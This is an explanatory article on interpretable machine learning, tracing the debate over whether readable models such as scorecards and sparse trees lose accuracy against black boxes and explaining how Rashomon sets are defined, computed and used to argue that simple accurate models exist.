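# Rashomon sets and the claim that interpretable models lose little accuracy

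## The claim that interpretable models lose little accuracy

Interpretable machine learning studies predictive models that a person can read, such as a short list of rules, a points score or a small decision tree. Typical problems include predicting who will repay a loan, who will be arrested again after release from jail, and which patient will get worse overnight. Many researchers hold that on such problems a readable model predicts about as well as even the most complicated model. If they are right, a bank or court that relies on an unreadable model gives up transparency for little or no gain in accuracy. Their main theoretical argument starts from the fact that many different models often predict with nearly equal accuracy on the same data set. They call these models a Rashomon set, after the Japanese film Rashomon, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same death.

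### Predicting from a table

In 2018, the American credit-scoring company FICO released a lending data set for a competition. Each row describes one borrower. Each of 23 columns, called features, holds one measured fact about the borrower's credit history, and another column records the outcome, which is whether the borrower defaulted. Researchers call data in this form tabular data.

An analyst first divides the rows into training data and test data. A learning algorithm then searches a set of models, called the model class, for one with low loss on the training data. The model class might be all decision trees of depth three, for instance. Loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and the simplest kind counts the wrong ones. The test data give a fairer score because the search doesn't use them. A flexible enough model can fit chance patterns in its training data and then do badly on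 new borrowers.

Accuracy is the share of test rows that the model classifies correctly. AUC, the other common score, is the chance that the model ranks a random borrower who defaulted as riskier than a random one who repaid; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model can do well on one score and badly on the other. If only 5 borrowers in 100 default, a rule that predicts repayment for everybody is 95% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5.

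Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on the FICO dataset in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. Boosted trees, which add up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the previous ones, reached 72.3% test accuracy and an AUC of 0.789. A single tree with seven leaves (end points, each with its own prediction) reached about 72% accuracy.

### Reading a model and explaining one

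The seven-leaf tree is an interpretable model because a person can follow its structure from input to prediction. A loan officer, for example, can trace any borrower's path through it. The boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of too many trees for anyone to follow, so it is a black box.

The ensemble's owner can still give the borrower a reason by adding a post-hoc explanation, a separate account of the prediction produced after training. One common method, LIME, fits a small linear model to the ensemble's outputs for cases close to the borrower's. The borrower then learns the small model's weights, which may not match what the ensemble computed.

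### Breiman's dilemma and Hoadley's scorecard

The argument about accuracy goes back to Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley. His essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) divided statisticians into two camps. The larger camp, which he estimated at 98% of statisticians, assumes a formula for how nature produced the data and fits its parameters. The smaller camp treats the mechanism as unknown and judges a model by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman belonged to the smaller camp and wanted it to grow.

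Leo Breiman wrote that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors," and he called this the Occam dilemma. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, his own method, in which 50 or 100 trees vote, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He supported the grades with test errors on ten data sets, half of which appear here. The single trees came from CART, an algorithm he had published with colleagues in 1984.

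| Data set | Forest error (%) | Single-tree error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 3.4 | 12.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Breast cancer | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Glass | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Diabetes | 24.2 | 25.3 |

The size of the gap varies a great deal, from nearly eleven points on digits to about one on diabetes.

Breiman also used a medical example, with 155 hepatitis patients and 19 measurements on each. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, reduced this to 17.4%, and a random forest reduced it to 12.3%. He granted that doctors could read the regression and would prefer it, but he thought this was the wrong way to choose. He saw the goal as accurate information, which an analyst could get from the forest by scrambling one variable at a time and recording how much the error rose, a method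 that would now count as post-hoc explanation.

One of his own figures helps the other side, though. The forest picked out two important variables, and logistic regression on one of them alone had an error of 15.7%, better than logistic regression on all nineteen. So part of the five-point gap came from a poor choice of simple model. What remains is 3.4 points, or about five patients in 155. (Breiman did need the forest to find the variable.)

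Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), replied in the same issue. His company had sold scorecards since the 1960s. A scorecard divides each feature into ranges, gives each range a number of points and adds up the points. Hoadley had fitted one with 27 characteristics and 162 point weights, which he called the Fat Scorecard. He then tried adding adjustments for particular groups of customers, but none improved its performance on the test sample. A colleague had earlier built a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data, and the scorecard slightly outperformed it. Hoadley added that he could not promise this for every data set.

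Breiman answered that the Fair, Isaac method looked like an exception. In credit rating, he wrote, accuracy comes first and interpretability "can be finessed". He described a money manager who fitted trees to the inputs and outputs of his neural networks and showed clients the trees to keep them happy. Hoadley gave no error rates, and Breiman gave no credit data in reply. It is also doubtful whether anyone can make sense of 162 weights, although each one is just the number of points given for a single fact.

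### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and first author of the FICO comparison, has since become a leading advocate of Hoadley's position. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the following year, she called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. The word "necessarily" makes this a modest claim, since one good counterexample to the trade-off would establish it. She went further by adding that, among the many applications she had worked on in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not yet found a high-stakes one that needed a complete black box.

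Much of the paper is about explanations of black-box models. Rudin argued that if an explanation matched the black box everywhere, it would be the same model and the black box would be redundant. Any explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the person receiving it cannot tell where. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's predictions can misdescribe how the model computes them. Her example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she had worked with, so a second model could imitate the first fairly well with a rule based on race. A defendant would then hear that race was the reason, although the original model never used it.

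She also worried that a judge who knows something that is not in the database cannot tell how much to adjust a score whose workings are hidden. Her other worry was that long questionnaires invite mistakes. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, takes more than 130 inputs. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. This problem comes from the number of inputs, so a readable model with 130 inputs would have it too.

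*Stop Explaining* also counts a secret formula as a black box, however simple it is, and COMPAS is a secret formula. Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Her finding that a three-rule list predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS is therefore a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence that interpretable models can match boosted trees or neural networks.

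Some recent work defends pairing a black box with explanations, the combination Rudin attacks. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turned explanations into predictors and found that they lost little accuracy relative to the black box. The black box had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a readable additive model, which sums one curve per feature. This difference is evidence of a real accuracy gap on those data. The study is weaker evidence against Rudin's point about race, because an explanation can match the black box's predictions and still name the wrong feature.

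Rudin's conviction that interpretable models lose little accuracy came from a project on electrical failures under New York City, with records going back to the 1890s or earlier. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came after power engineers read the simple models, spotted what was wrong and helped repair the data. A black box could also train on the repaired data, but Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls that boosting and other complex methods never improved on logistic regression on this project, whatever her team tried.

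The 2025 essay also states the claim in its current form, that very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes on most tabular problems with noise in the outcome, meaning randomness that remains once all the features are known. On this view, Hoadley's result was typical. Rudin thinks Breiman counted only linear models and CART trees as "simple", whereas she includes additive models and carefully optimised trees, anything that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Some of their disagreement is therefore about which models count as simple. She accepts that very complex networks dominate in computer vision and language, where the right label is seldom in doubt.

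She held the same position in 2026. *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report by INFORMS on her keynote to that society of analytics professionals, describes her argument that where outcomes are uncertain, nobody is justified in defaulting to a black box if an interpretable model does just as well. In an August interview, AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she said that simple models match complex ones under very general conditions when the data are noisy, and that nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for a large language model.

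Many researchers still seem unpersuaded that interpretable models lose little accuracy. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) starts from a tension between interpretability and accuracy and proposes a hybrid in which a simple model handles the easy cases and passes the hard ones to a black box. *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the existence of the trade-off as contentious.

### Four claims that travel together

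People on both sides tend to argue about "the trade-off" as if it were one thing. At least four claims are in play:

1. For a given problem, some interpretable model is nearly as accurate as the best black box.
2. An analyst can find that model at a reasonable cost in computing and expert time.
3. Both of these hold for most high-stakes problems with tabular data.
4. They also hold for images, language and other data that do not come in tables.

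The argument from Rashomon sets directly concerns only whether accurate interpretable models exist. Rudin acknowledged in 2018 that such models "may be hard to find through optimization".

An accurate, simple model can exist without a standard algorithm finding it. Suppose a lender records 1,000 yes-or-no facts about each borrower, each true of half the borrowers and independent of the others. Suppose also that people default exactly when they have changed either job or address in the past year, but not both. A tree with four leaves predicts every default. CART builds a tree one split at a time, choosing the split that gives the largest immediate improvement. Half of the people who changed jobs default, and so do half of those who didn't, so splitting on job change gains nothing. The same is true of address. CART is therefore no more likely to start with either of these facts than with any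 of the 998 irrelevant ones. An analyst who relies on it will probably conclude that small trees cannot predict default well.

A computer could easily find the answer by trying all 499,500 pairs of facts, but a similar rule over five facts would require trying about 8.25 trillion groups. Real credit data seldom follow such awkward rules. Still, Rudin accuses Breiman of judging decision trees in general by the trees that CART could find. She may well be right, but the essay does not rerun his ten comparisons with better trees, so it does not show how much of the accuracy gap on letters or digits they would close.

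Searching for an accurate interpretable model takes both computing time and people's time. Semenova (2024), in *In Pursuit of Simplicity*, a dissertation whose main result favours simple models, notes that optimising for them is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real tables and found that those which explicitly optimise for sparsity take significantly longer to train. Rudin mentions a collaborator who spent months trying to build a medical score by hand before an algorithm helped him. She argues that in high-stakes decisions, avoiding a flawed model is worth the extra work. That seems fair, but she concedes that many organisations have no analysts trained to do it.

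### How much is "little"?

For a lender with 100,000 applicants, losing even half a percentage point of accuracy means 500 more wrong decisions, each either a refusal to someone who would have repaid or a loan that goes bad.

The same gain in accuracy also removes a larger share of the errors when the starting accuracy is higher. Going from 72% to 72.5% removes about one error in 56, while going from 99% to 99.5% removes half of them. In Breiman's table, the forest removes nearly three quarters of the single tree's errors on the letters data and about 4% on the diabetes data. For AUC, the difference between 0.917 and 0.900 means that the black box correctly orders 17 more out of every 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case. How much that matters depends on how people use the ranking.

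Gaps this small are also hard to detect. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error on the accuracy of a model that is right 72% of the time is about 1.4 points, and reducing it to a quarter of a point takes about 32,000 cases. Scoring both models on the same cases usually helps, but rarely enough to detect a half-point gap with a small test set. In the FICO comparison by Rudin and colleagues, each model's accuracy varied by roughly two points across ten test samples. A finding of "no difference" on data like these does not rule out the lender's 500 decisions.

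Rudin suggested in 2018 that regulators might forbid black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A regulator who adopted that rule would have to specify how close the two models' performance must be to count as equal.

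## What a Rashomon set is and how it is measured

The tolerance, written θ, is the margin within which models count as equally good. Let F be a model class, L(f) the loss of a model f on some data, and f* the model in F with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set contains every model f in F for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) define a Rashomon set as the models in a class whose error is at most θ above that of the best model in the class. Suppose a class has five models, with error rates of 0.200, 0.205, 0.212, 0.230 and 0.260. At θ = 0.01 the cut-off is 0.210, and the set contains the first two models. At θ = 0.02 the cut-off rises to 0.220, and the set also includes the model at 0.212.

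Each analyst has to choose θ, because the mathematics does not determine it. Definitions also vary. Some researchers set the tolerance as a percentage of the best loss, so a 5% tolerance on a best loss of 0.200 gives the same cut-off of 0.210. Many add a penalty for complexity to the loss, which can greatly change which models are in the set. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, a ten-leaf tree with an error of 0.200 scores 0.300, while a four-leaf tree with an error of 0.212 scores 0.252. The smaller tree now has the better score, and the more accurate one falls outside the set at θ = 0.02.

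### Training data and the whole population

Analysts compute the set from the data they have, and Semenova and colleagues call this the empirical Rashomon set. The true Rashomon set uses each model's expected loss over the whole population the data came from, so nobody can compute it. The difference matters when the tolerance is small, because a new sample of 1,000 borrowers could easily reverse the order of the models at 0.205 and 0.212.

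Semenova and colleagues prove a partial guarantee that applies when an analyst chooses a model and a cut-off before seeing the data, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. The chance that the model meets the cut-off on n training cases while its population loss is more than t above it is at most e^(−2nt²). For t = 0.01, this limit is 82% with 1,000 cases, 14% with 10,000 and practically zero with 100,000. The guarantee does not carry over directly to a model that the analyst picked because it did well on the same data.

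### Ratios of models and ratios of predictions

The Rashomon ratio is the size of the Rashomon set divided by the size of the whole class. It is the chance that a model drawn at random from the class belongs to the set. In the five-model example, the ratio is 2/5 at θ = 0.01 and 3/5 at θ = 0.02.

The ratio is tiny for realistic model classes. With ten yes-or-no features, there are more than 10¹⁸ possible decision trees of depth four or less. Semenova and colleagues estimated the ratio for trees of depth seven on real data sets, and even the values they considered large were around one in 10³⁹. Random sampling would almost never find a tree in the set, so they sampled trees whose leaves were already labeled to fit the training data and corrected the estimate for the resulting bias. They measured the ratio because they argue that a large set is likely to contain a simple model, which the next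 section discusses.

Counting models means that the ratio can change even when the class gains no new predictions. For example, a tree that checks job change and then address change can make exactly the same predictions as one that checks them in the opposite order. Suppose the model at 0.205 is such a tree and the analyst lists both versions. The class now has six members, three of them in the set at θ = 0.01, so the ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

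The pattern Rashomon ratio avoids this by counting distinct patterns, where a pattern is the full list of a model's predictions on the training rows. It divides the number of patterns that models in the Rashomon set produce by the number that the whole model class can produce. Listing a tree twice leaves the ratio at 2/5.

The pattern ratio has its own weakness when the model class is very flexible. With ten training rows and a yes-or-no outcome, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of predictions. If the class can produce all of them, the best model makes no mistakes, and at θ = 0.1 the Rashomon set contains the 11 patterns with at most one mistake. The pattern ratio is then 11/1,024, or about 1%, whatever the ten rows contain.

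### The ellipsoid in ridge regression

Classes such as linear models have infinitely many members, so the size of a Rashomon set within them is measured as a volume instead of a count. Ridge regression is a rare case where this volume has an exact formula. It predicts a number as a weighted sum of the features and chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors plus a constant C times the sum of squared weights.

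Take two features whose columns are uncorrelated and centred on zero. If an analyst moves the first weight by a and the second by b away from their best values, the loss rises by (S₁ + C)a² + (S₂ + C)b², where S₁ and S₂ are the sums of squared values in the two columns. Let S₁ + C be 100 and S₂ + C be 25, and let θ = 1. The Rashomon set is then every pair of weights with

100a² + 25b² ≤ 1

This is an ellipse with half-widths of 0.1 and 0.2, and its area is π × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.063. With p features the set is an ellipsoid of volume

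π^(p/2) θ^(p/2) / Γ(p/2 + 1) × ∏ 1/√(σᵢ² + C)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and the σᵢ are the singular values of the data table (in the example, σ₁² = S₁ and σ₂² = S₂). Two nearly identical features make one singular value very small. This makes the ellipsoid very long in one direction, because shifting weight from one feature to its near-copy barely raises the loss.

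Calculating a ratio also requires the size of the class. If both weights can range from −1 to 1, the class has an area of 4 and the ratio is about 1.6%. If they can range from −10 to 10, the area is 400 and the ratio drops to 0.016%, although the good models are the same. The ratio also depends on the units. When age is in days instead of years, the weight that gives the same predictions is 365 times smaller. Without the penalty, the ellipse becomes 365 times narrower, and the ratio shrinks by the same factor if the limits on the weights don't change. A Rashomon ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing exactly how the analyst defined the class.

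The formula uses only the features, C and θ, so the outcomes affect where the ellipse lies but not its size. An analyst could replace every outcome with a random number and get the same volume. A large Rashomon set in ridge regression is therefore no evidence that its models predict well. Semenova and colleagues point out that for most other methods the outcomes do affect the volume.

### Listing every good tree

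A ratio gives the size of a set without listing its members. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, were the first to list a complete Rashomon set for sparse decision trees on real data. They score a tree by its error rate plus a penalty λ for each leaf. Their algorithm, TreeFARMS, finds the lowest score and sets the cut-off a chosen percentage above it. It then builds trees piece by piece, computing the lowest score that any completion of each unfinished tree could reach. If that score is over the cut-off, it discards the unfinished tree and all its completions.

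The sets can be too large to hold in memory. On COMPAS data, which record the criminal histories of American defendants and whether police later re-arrested them, a penalty of 0.005 and a tolerance of 15% gave 10¹² trees. That tolerance is generous, since it would admit trees that score 0.40 if the best tree scored 0.35. Different trees can also make the same predictions, so the number of different predictors is probably smaller.

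Refitting an ordinary algorithm many times is a poor substitute for a full search. On Monk2, a small benchmark, the full search by Xin and colleagues found about 10⁸ trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, BART, a Bayesian method that samples trees, produced 488 distinct ones.

TreeFARMS often runs out of memory on larger tables. PRAXIS, which Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) present in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, gives up the guarantee of finding every tree in exchange for speed. It works with a budget of mistakes plus leaf penalties:

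1. A fast heuristic builds one good tree on all the training rows. If that tree scores 223, a tolerance of 3% gives a budget of about 230.
2. PRAXIS splits the rows on each feature in turn and runs the heuristic on both halves. If the two scores add up to more than 230, it drops the split.
3. Suppose the heuristic scores 120 on the left half and 100 on the right. The split survives, and the left half gets a budget of 230 − 100 = 130. PRAXIS repeats the whole procedure there and keeps every subtree that costs 130 or less.
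4. If the cheapest left subtree costs 115, the right half gets a budget of 115. If the search on the right then finds a subtree that costs only 97, the left budget rises to 133 and PRAXIS searches that side again.
5. PRAXIS stores a leaf wherever a single prediction fits the remaining budget, and it stops splitting at the depth limit. Each left subtree combines with each right subtree that the budget allows.

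Every tree PRAXIS keeps is within the budget, but it can miss other trees that are too. If the heuristic does badly on one half of a split where a better subtree exists, PRAXIS can drop a split it should have kept.

Heile and colleagues compared the run times of TreeFARMS and SORTeD, a newer exact algorithm. The times below are in seconds, for trees of depth five, a leaf penalty of 0.02 and a tolerance of 3%. A dash means the algorithm did not finish within 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory.

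| Data set | Rows | Yes-or-no features | PRAXIS | TreeFARMS | SORTeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 | 65 | 7 |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 0.79 | 553 | 683 |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | 26 | – | 65,145 |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 | – | 123,776 |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 2,375 | – | – |

They also measured recall, the share of the true set's trees that PRAXIS found, on 22 data sets for which they had the complete set. They tested two leaf penalties on each data set. Average recall was at least 0.984 in all 44 tests and rounded to 1.000 in 34 of them. Nobody can check recall on a table like Higgs, where the exact algorithms fail and an approximation is most useful. Even so, the results remove much of the practical objection that computing Rashomon sets of trees takes too many computing resources.

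### Additive models

*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adapts the ellipsoid to additive models. The paper's models give each range of a feature a weight, as Hoadley's scorecard did. When the outcome is yes or no, the Rashomon set no longer has an exact formula, but for fixed ranges it is still convex, meaning that any weighted average of two models in the set is also in the set.

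Near the best weights, the loss is almost quadratic, as in ridge regression, and this gives a first ellipsoid. The algorithm then enlarges the ellipsoid step by step, drawing sample models from it and adding a penalty whenever one falls outside the true set. At equal volume, the final ellipsoid contained a larger share of good models than any alternative tested.

Fitting one ellipsoid took between 300 and 1,100 seconds. Merging two neighbouring ranges then gives a simpler model in which their weights must be equal. This constraint slices the ellipsoid with a plane. The slice is also an ellipsoid, and computing it took less than a thousandth of a second.

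### Near the best of what?

All of these methods compare a model with the best model in its own class. A Rashomon set of sparse trees contains the trees that are nearly as good as the best sparse tree. Its size therefore gives no information about the accuracy gap between the best sparse tree and the best black box.

If the models at 0.200 and 0.205 in the five-model example are boosted ensembles and the other three are small trees, the best error among the trees is 0.212. At θ = 0.02, the Rashomon set of trees contains the models at 0.212 and 0.230. When trees and ensembles are in one class, the cut-off is 0.220, which excludes the tree at 0.230. At θ = 0.01, the joint set contains no trees. TreeFARMS would report the same count for COMPAS even if all 10¹² trees were five points worse than a boosted ensemble.

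Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, measure the set against the best model across several classes. (CASH stands for combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation, and hyperparameters are a learning algorithm's settings.) The classes included boosted trees, neural networks, support vector machines, linear models, CART trees and optimal sparse trees. They drew 8,000 settings for each algorithm and admitted models within 5% of the best loss. Their search method uses the settings it has tried to predict the loss of others, and concentrates on those whose membership is most uncertain. The resulting set contains only models that an algorithm produces under some setting, so it omits any good tree that no setting produces.

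Of the three tasks shown in detail, only COMPAS had a joint set that included optimal sparse trees, alongside models from every other class. On the breast cancer and car evaluation data, these trees did not predict well enough to be included. This is direct evidence that a class can have its own Rashomon set but have no models in the joint set.

The test put sparse trees at a slight disadvantage. The algorithm that builds them minimises the number of mistakes, but Ewald and colleagues scored the classification tasks by the squared error of the predicted probabilities. A percentage tolerance is also very strict on easy problems: 5% of a loss of 0.20 is 0.01, but 5% of 0.02 is only 0.001. The trees may therefore have missed the cut-off by an amount that few users would notice.

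### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

Two models can be equally accurate and still make different predictions for the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. On 1,000 borrowers, the models with errors of 0.200 and 0.205 make 200 and 205 mistakes. With a yes-or-no outcome, they disagree exactly where one is wrong and the other is right. They disagree on 5 borrowers if the second model repeats all of the first one's mistakes, and on 405 if they share no mistakes. A lender cannot determine from the error rates alone which case applies.

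A lender who replaces a boosted ensemble with an equally accurate scorecard may therefore refuse different people. Some applicants would be approved under one good model and refused under another, and it is hard to explain to them why the lender chose one over the other. But an expert can also search the set for a model that is easier to read or fits medical knowledge better.

In an intensive care example from Zhong and colleagues, one additive model had a sudden dip in its curve for a measure of how well a patient's lungs take up oxygen. They drew 10,000 models from the approximate Rashomon set, and 7,012 of them had a downward jump at the same place. In some of the others, the jump went upward. Only about one patient in 8,000 had values in that range, so the direction of the jump hardly changed the loss. But for those patients, the choice of model could raise or lower the predicted risk.

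Ewald and colleagues measured disagreement among models using Rashomon capacity, a score for how widely predictions spread across a set. The sets of sparse trees from TreeFARMS tended to have a wider spread than the joint sets but also worse predictions, so some of their disagreement may come from weaker models. On COMPAS, however, the joint set had both better predictions and more disagreement than the set of sparse trees. The models also differed in how much they relied on one yes-or-no feature about prior offences. It was the most important feature in some sparse trees and unused in others, while most models in the joint set gave it moderate weight.

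## The argument that a large Rashomon set contains a simple model

Searching for an accurate simple model can take a lot of computing, and an analyst who doubts that one exists has little reason to start. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, the published version of their 2019 study of Rashomon curves and volumes, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) asked whether anyone can show that such a model exists, or probably exists, before looking for it. They argue that when many models in a complicated class predict almost as well as the best one, at least one of the good models is probably simple.

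Two theorems support the argument that a large Rashomon set contains a simple model. One uses distances between models, and the other treats the simple models as a random draw from the complicated ones. Semenova's *In Pursuit of Simplicity* proves both and reports an experiment on 38 data sets.

### Counting simple models by distance

The distance between two models measures how much their predictions differ. The theorem about distances has four premises:

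1. The simple class lies inside the complex class.
2. Every model in the complex class's Rashomon set has a simple model within distance δ of it.
3. The loss is K-Lipschitz, which means that two models a distance δ apart differ in loss by at most K × δ.
4. The Rashomon set is large enough to hold balls of radius δ. A ball is the collection of all models within δ of a central one.

The Rashomon set therefore contains at least as many simple models as its 2δ-packing number, which is the largest number of models one can pick from the set so that every two are more than 2δ apart.

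Suppose someone can pick 50 such models, with every two of them more than 2δ apart. Each has a simple model within δ. No simple model can be within δ of two of the 50, because those two would then be at most 2δ apart. There must therefore be at least 50 different simple models.

The proof must also show that these 50 simple models predict well enough to belong to the set, but the dissertation omits this step. Suppose K = 1, δ = 0.01 and θ = 0.03, and the best model has a loss of 0.200, so the cut-off is 0.230. A complex model with a loss of 0.225 is in the set, but its simple neighbour could have a loss of 0.235, which is outside it. This is easily fixed by counting only complex models with a loss of 0.220 or less, because their simple neighbours must then have a loss of 0.230 or less. The theorem then holds with fewer simple models, provided that K × δ is no larger than θ.

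The theorem also guarantees that the simple models' training scores are a good guide to their performance on new cases. A related formula for finite classes shows why a small class helps. With 10,000 training rows and a class of 100,000 models, there is a 99.5% chance that every model's training error rate is within 3.0 points of its population error rate. There are about 10¹⁸⁷ full decision trees of depth seven on 20 yes-or-no features, and for that class the same formula gives a margin of 14.8 points.

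### What the size of the set adds

Closeness and smoothness are enough to guarantee one accurate simple model, so an analyst who could establish both would not need to know the size of the Rashomon set. The best complex model has a simple model within δ of it, and that simple model's loss is at most K × δ higher. In the example, at least one simple model therefore has a loss of 0.210 or less.

A larger Rashomon set offers more simple models to choose from, which is useful if a doctor wants one that also fits medical knowledge. It can also make a cruder class of simple models good enough. K is the steepest rate at which the loss can change anywhere. Where the loss is flatter, models much further than θ/K from the best one can still be in the set, so a simple model doesn't have to be as close to the best one. Rudin gives the example of polynomials, where a large enough ball of good polynomials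 may include one of a lower degree.

This argument depends on the radius of the largest ball that fits in the set, whereas the Rashomon ratio measures volume. In the ridge regression example, the Rashomon set was an ellipse with half-widths of 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose a simple model is one whose two weights are multiples of 0.1, as in a points score. Every point in the plane is within 0.071 of such a pair of weights. The ellipse contains a circle of radius 0.1 around its centre, so the ellipse must contain a simple model.

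An ellipse with half-widths of 0.01 and 2 has the same area. If the first weight is 0.05 at its centre, it can only vary between 0.04 and 0.06, so the set contains no simple model of this kind. But the ellipse may allow a different kind of simplicity. If the best value of the second weight is between −2 and 2, the analyst can probably set it to zero, or close to it, and do without that feature.

Rudin concludes that a large Rashomon effect and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity are generally "not compatible". The two ellipses suggest that whether they are compatible depends on the shape of the Rashomon set and on what counts as simple.

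### How many pieces a simple model may need

The premise that the simple class lies inside the complex one is easy to satisfy, since an analyst can always add the simple models to the complex class. Smoothness depends on the loss. The squared error of a predicted probability is smooth, with K equal to 2, but the count of wrong decisions is not. Predicted risks of 49.9% and 50.1% are almost identical, but with a threshold of 50% they lead to opposite decisions, one of which is wrong. The count becomes smooth if the distance between two models is the share of people they classify differently, but then a simple model must make the same decisions as the complex model for nearly everybody.

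The closeness premise is harder to satisfy. *In Pursuit of Simplicity* draws on approximation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how well one class of functions can imitate another. One of its results concerns piecewise-constant models, which divide the cases into N pieces and make a single prediction in each, as a decision tree does. With d features, such a model can get within a distance of

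C × N^(−1/d)

of a complex model, where C depends on how steeply the complex model's predictions change. With one feature, ten times as many pieces reduce this bound to a tenth. With ten features, they reduce it by only about a fifth. Halving it takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many pieces, and reducing it to a tenth takes 10 billion times as many.

This is an upper bound. Many models need far fewer pieces, but some need that many. For example, a complex model might simply add up ten features that each range from 0 to 1, so its output ranges from 0 to 10. A one-leaf tree that always predicts 5 is wrong by at most 5. A tree that is never wrong by more than 0.5 needs at least 10 billion leaves, because each leaf covers a ten-dimensional box whose sides can add up to no more than 1, and such a box fills at most one part in 10 billion of the space.

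That tree is unreadable, but the model it imitates is a one-line sum, which a linear model would reproduce exactly. Whether a readable model exists can therefore depend on which class of simple models the analyst considers.

Another result in the same dissertation shows that N pieces are enough to approximate a model whose predictions range from m to M to within (M − m)/(2N) everywhere, whatever the number of features. Five pieces would bring every predicted probability within 0.1 of the complex model's. But the pieces can have any shape. One might be "everyone to whom the black box gives a risk between 40% and 60%", and a loan officer would have to run the black box to find out who belongs in it. Semenova's list of simple classes also includes one-layer neural networks. In these theorems, "simple" means mathematically less complex, which doesn't guarantee that a person can read the model.

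Real tabular data seem to be much easier to fit accurately with a simple model than the worst case. *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* (Boner, Chen and colleagues) reports how many leaves a sparse tree needs to reach black-box accuracy on eight recidivism and credit datasets. The number ranges from four for German credit data to ten for recidivism data from NIJ, and is five for both COMPAS and FICO. The theorem doesn't predict numbers this small. A five-leaf tree can also be as accurate as a black box without being close to it, because equally accurate models can disagree about many people. The closeness premise is therefore sufficient but not necessary for an accurate simple model to exist.

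### Simple models as a random draw

The other theorem does not use distances. Suppose the complex class contains 100,000 models, 1% of them are good, and the "simple" models are 526 drawn from the class at random, without repeats. There is then a 99.5% chance that at least one simple model is good.

In general, if the simple class F₁ is a random draw of |F₁| models from the complex class, it contains a good model with a probability of at least 1 − ε whenever the Rashomon ratio is at least

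1 − ε^(1/|F₁|)

The dissertation gives a required ratio of 0.53% for a class of 1,000 simple models, 0.053% for 10,000 and 0.0053% for 100,000. These figures match the formula with ε = 0.005. The full guarantee is 99% rather than 99.5% because it also allows for an unrepresentative training sample.

If the simple class contains a good model, the analyst can search that class alone, without knowing in advance which model is good. Suppose the best complex model has an error rate of 0.200 in the population, the tolerance is 0.01 and there are 10,000 training rows. Then there is a 99.5% probability that the best simple model has a training error of at most about 0.226.

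Semenova calls the random draw "an artificial example", since nobody chooses a simple class at random, but argues that it may still resemble how some simple classes are spread through complex ones. That is plausible for points scores, whose whole-number weights form an even grid among all possible weights. It is less plausible for small decision trees. A tree of depth four makes the same predictions as a tree of depth seven whose last three levels of splits have no effect, and very few trees of depth seven are like that.

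### Thirty-eight data sets

Semenova and her co-authors also looked for the predicted pattern in real data. They used 38 classification data sets, each with between 3 and 784 features, from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmark data. They trained five algorithms on each data set: logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees, and support vector machines with curved boundaries between the two outcomes. Logistic regression and CART represented the simple classes.

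No one can measure the Rashomon set of all five classes together, so the researchers used decision trees of depth seven as a stand-in. They divided each data set into five or ten folds, sampled 250,000 trees per fold and set the tolerance θ at five percentage points above the lowest training error that any of the five algorithms achieved. A large ratio here means that trees came close to the best black box, at least on the training data, which a count of good trees from TreeFARMS does not show.

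On the data sets with the largest ratios, the five algorithms' training scores were within about five points of one another, and each algorithm's test score was within about five points of its training score. None of the 38 data sets had both a large ratio and clearly different scores. When the ratio was small, all five algorithms still scored similarly on some data sets, but their scores varied widely on others.

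In their slides for a later paper, *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues say that larger ratios correlate with the existence of simple models, which is a fair description of this result. The dissertation's abstract goes further and claims to "formally show" that no trade-off exists for many data sets in high-stakes fields. The theorems show this only where their premises hold, and the experiment did not measure δ, K or the radius of any ball.

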